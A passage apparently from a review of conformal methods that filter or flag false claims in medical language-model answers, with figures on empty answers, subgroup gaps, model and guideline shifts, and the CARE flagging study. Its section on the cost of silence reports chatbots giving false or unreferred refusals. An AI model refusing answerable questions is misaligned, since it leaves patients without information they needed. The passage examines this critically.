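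An answer with every claim removed also counts as having no false claims. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, returns nothing for 60 of them and leaves a false claim in 10 of the other 40 answers. It meets the 90% target because 90 of the 100 responses contain no false claim, but 25% of the non-empty answers contain one. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that are not empty, and the share of those that are entirely true. They found that strict targets often left answers empty or useless. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search several times.

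In the original tests, on 50 questions of each type, filtering increased the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claim from roughly 30% to 80%, while keeping about half the claims. Filtering removed more claims from medical answers. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to several thousand medical questions. At a 90% target, the original method kept 24% of the claims, and a better score that combined four signals kept 39%.

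For a question about how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, meeting the 90% target meant deleting almost the whole answer. Cherian and colleagues also developed a version that lowers the target for each question until about 70% of the claims can stay, then reports the lower figure. For the shingles question, it kept nearly everything with a guarantee of 63%. The reader gets more information this way, but there is up to a 37% chance that at least one claim is false, and the reader can't tell which.

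The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In this study, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, many written by language models. The 90% figure therefore measures agreement with those references, which may be wrong.

### Patients, topics and guidelines outside the guarantee

A system can meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse for some patients. For example, if 95% of its answers about common conditions and only 50% of its answers about rare diseases were free of false claims, the overall rate would still be just over 90% when rare diseases made up a tenth of the questions. A patient with a rare disease could not tell this from the overall figure.

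In their drug-label test, Shrestha and Kim aimed to keep errors to 5% of accepted items, rather than asking whether a whole answer was free of errors. GPT-4.1 was 97.7% accurate across all 110,664 items, so a single threshold for the whole set withheld almost nothing. Separate thresholds for each label section gave very different results.

| Section of the drug label | Items withheld | Accuracy of accepted items |
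|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 0% | 98.7% |
| Contraindications | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Drug interactions | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Use in children | 100% | None accepted |

Only 74.3% of the items on use in children were correct, and no threshold could bring their error rate down to 5%. These items made up less than 2% of the total but about a fifth of the errors. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have released them all. Setting a threshold for each topic solves this problem but requires enough labelled examples on every topic.

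Their method also missed its 90% accuracy target on the X-ray reports, where accepted items were 87.6% correct for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. The rule chose the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled examples and left no margin for chance, so a small shortfall on new items is unsurprising. Even to reach these accuracies, the method had to withhold 59% of GPT-4.1's items and 20% of Llama's.

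Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* describes a GPT model that used intensive-care notes to predict whether patients would die. Its conformal prediction sets included the true outcome more than 90% of the time overall, but notably less often for patients who survived.

The guarantee can fail when new questions differ from the examples. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer that didn't use a language model, applied conformal methods to a different group of patients. The best method reached only about 85%, against a target of 95%.

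Changing the language model can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues set a threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by Qwen3-4B. The share of answers with no false claims fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also pushed the share far below the target. When the team put the same proportion of false claims into the labelled examples, the system met its target again but returned many more empty answers.

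Labelled examples, like answer keys, go out of date. A threshold based on examples from before April 2024 could keep letting through answers that give the old starting age for mammograms, while the system still reported a 90% guarantee. When a guideline changes, developers have to replace the document, relabel the affected examples and recalculate the threshold.

### The cost of silence

Refusing has a downside whenever the system could have given a useful answer, as with GPT-4's false refusals in the Japanese cancer study and perhaps some of UpToDate Expert AI's refusals. The size of that downside also depends on where people look next. Suppose a system declines 20 questions and would have answered six of them wrong. If all 20 people then ask a chatbot that is wrong 40% of the time, they will get eight wrong answers instead of six. The first system's error rate will improve, but its users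 will be worse informed. Refusing reduces errors overall only if the system would have been wrong on those questions more often than the source people turn to instead.

After the cancer website's chatbots refused to answer a question about anticancer mushrooms, a patient could have turned to a Google version and received a recommendation for turkey tail. Looking elsewhere isn't always worse, though, since the control group in the Oxford trial did no worse than the people using chatbots. None of the abstention tests described here followed patients after a refusal to see whether they searched the web, called a doctor or gave up. Giving up can also be dangerous, as the NOHARM team's estimate for doing nothing showed.

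A partial answer avoids some of these drawbacks. Filtering by claim can keep a well-supported statement about what a drug does while dropping a doubtful one about its dose. But it may also remove a warning. If the system keeps "terlipressin controls bleeding" but drops a true sentence about patients with heart disease, the conformal guarantee still holds, because it covers only false claims that remain. A notice that something is missing would at least give the reader a reason to check.

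When a question lacks a key detail, the system can ask for it. Machcha's test allowed only answering or abstaining, but a doctor with the same incomplete case would usually ask the patient another question. When the source lacks the answer, the system can refer the person to a nurse or an advice line, which the Japanese chatbots rarely did when they refused to answer.

For professional users, a system can mark doubtful text and leave it in place. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical summaries, using a conformal method to decide which sentences to flag. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. Across five sets of documents, the actual figure was 6% to 13%, and the system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. GPT-5 supplied the labels for these results. In 46 separate documents labelled by clinicians, the system flagged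 88% of the unsupported sentences.

CARE also marks important source sentences that the summary seems to have left out. This creates much more work. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it marked an average of 236 source sentences per document, about two thirds of the text.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0% when clinicians had these flags, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians themselves detected rose only to 60.3%, so they apparently passed over many omissions that the software had flagged. Bedi and colleagues gave the flags to clinicians who could compare the summary with the patient's records. A patient reading a flagged answer at home may have nothing to check it against and would still need someone to ask.
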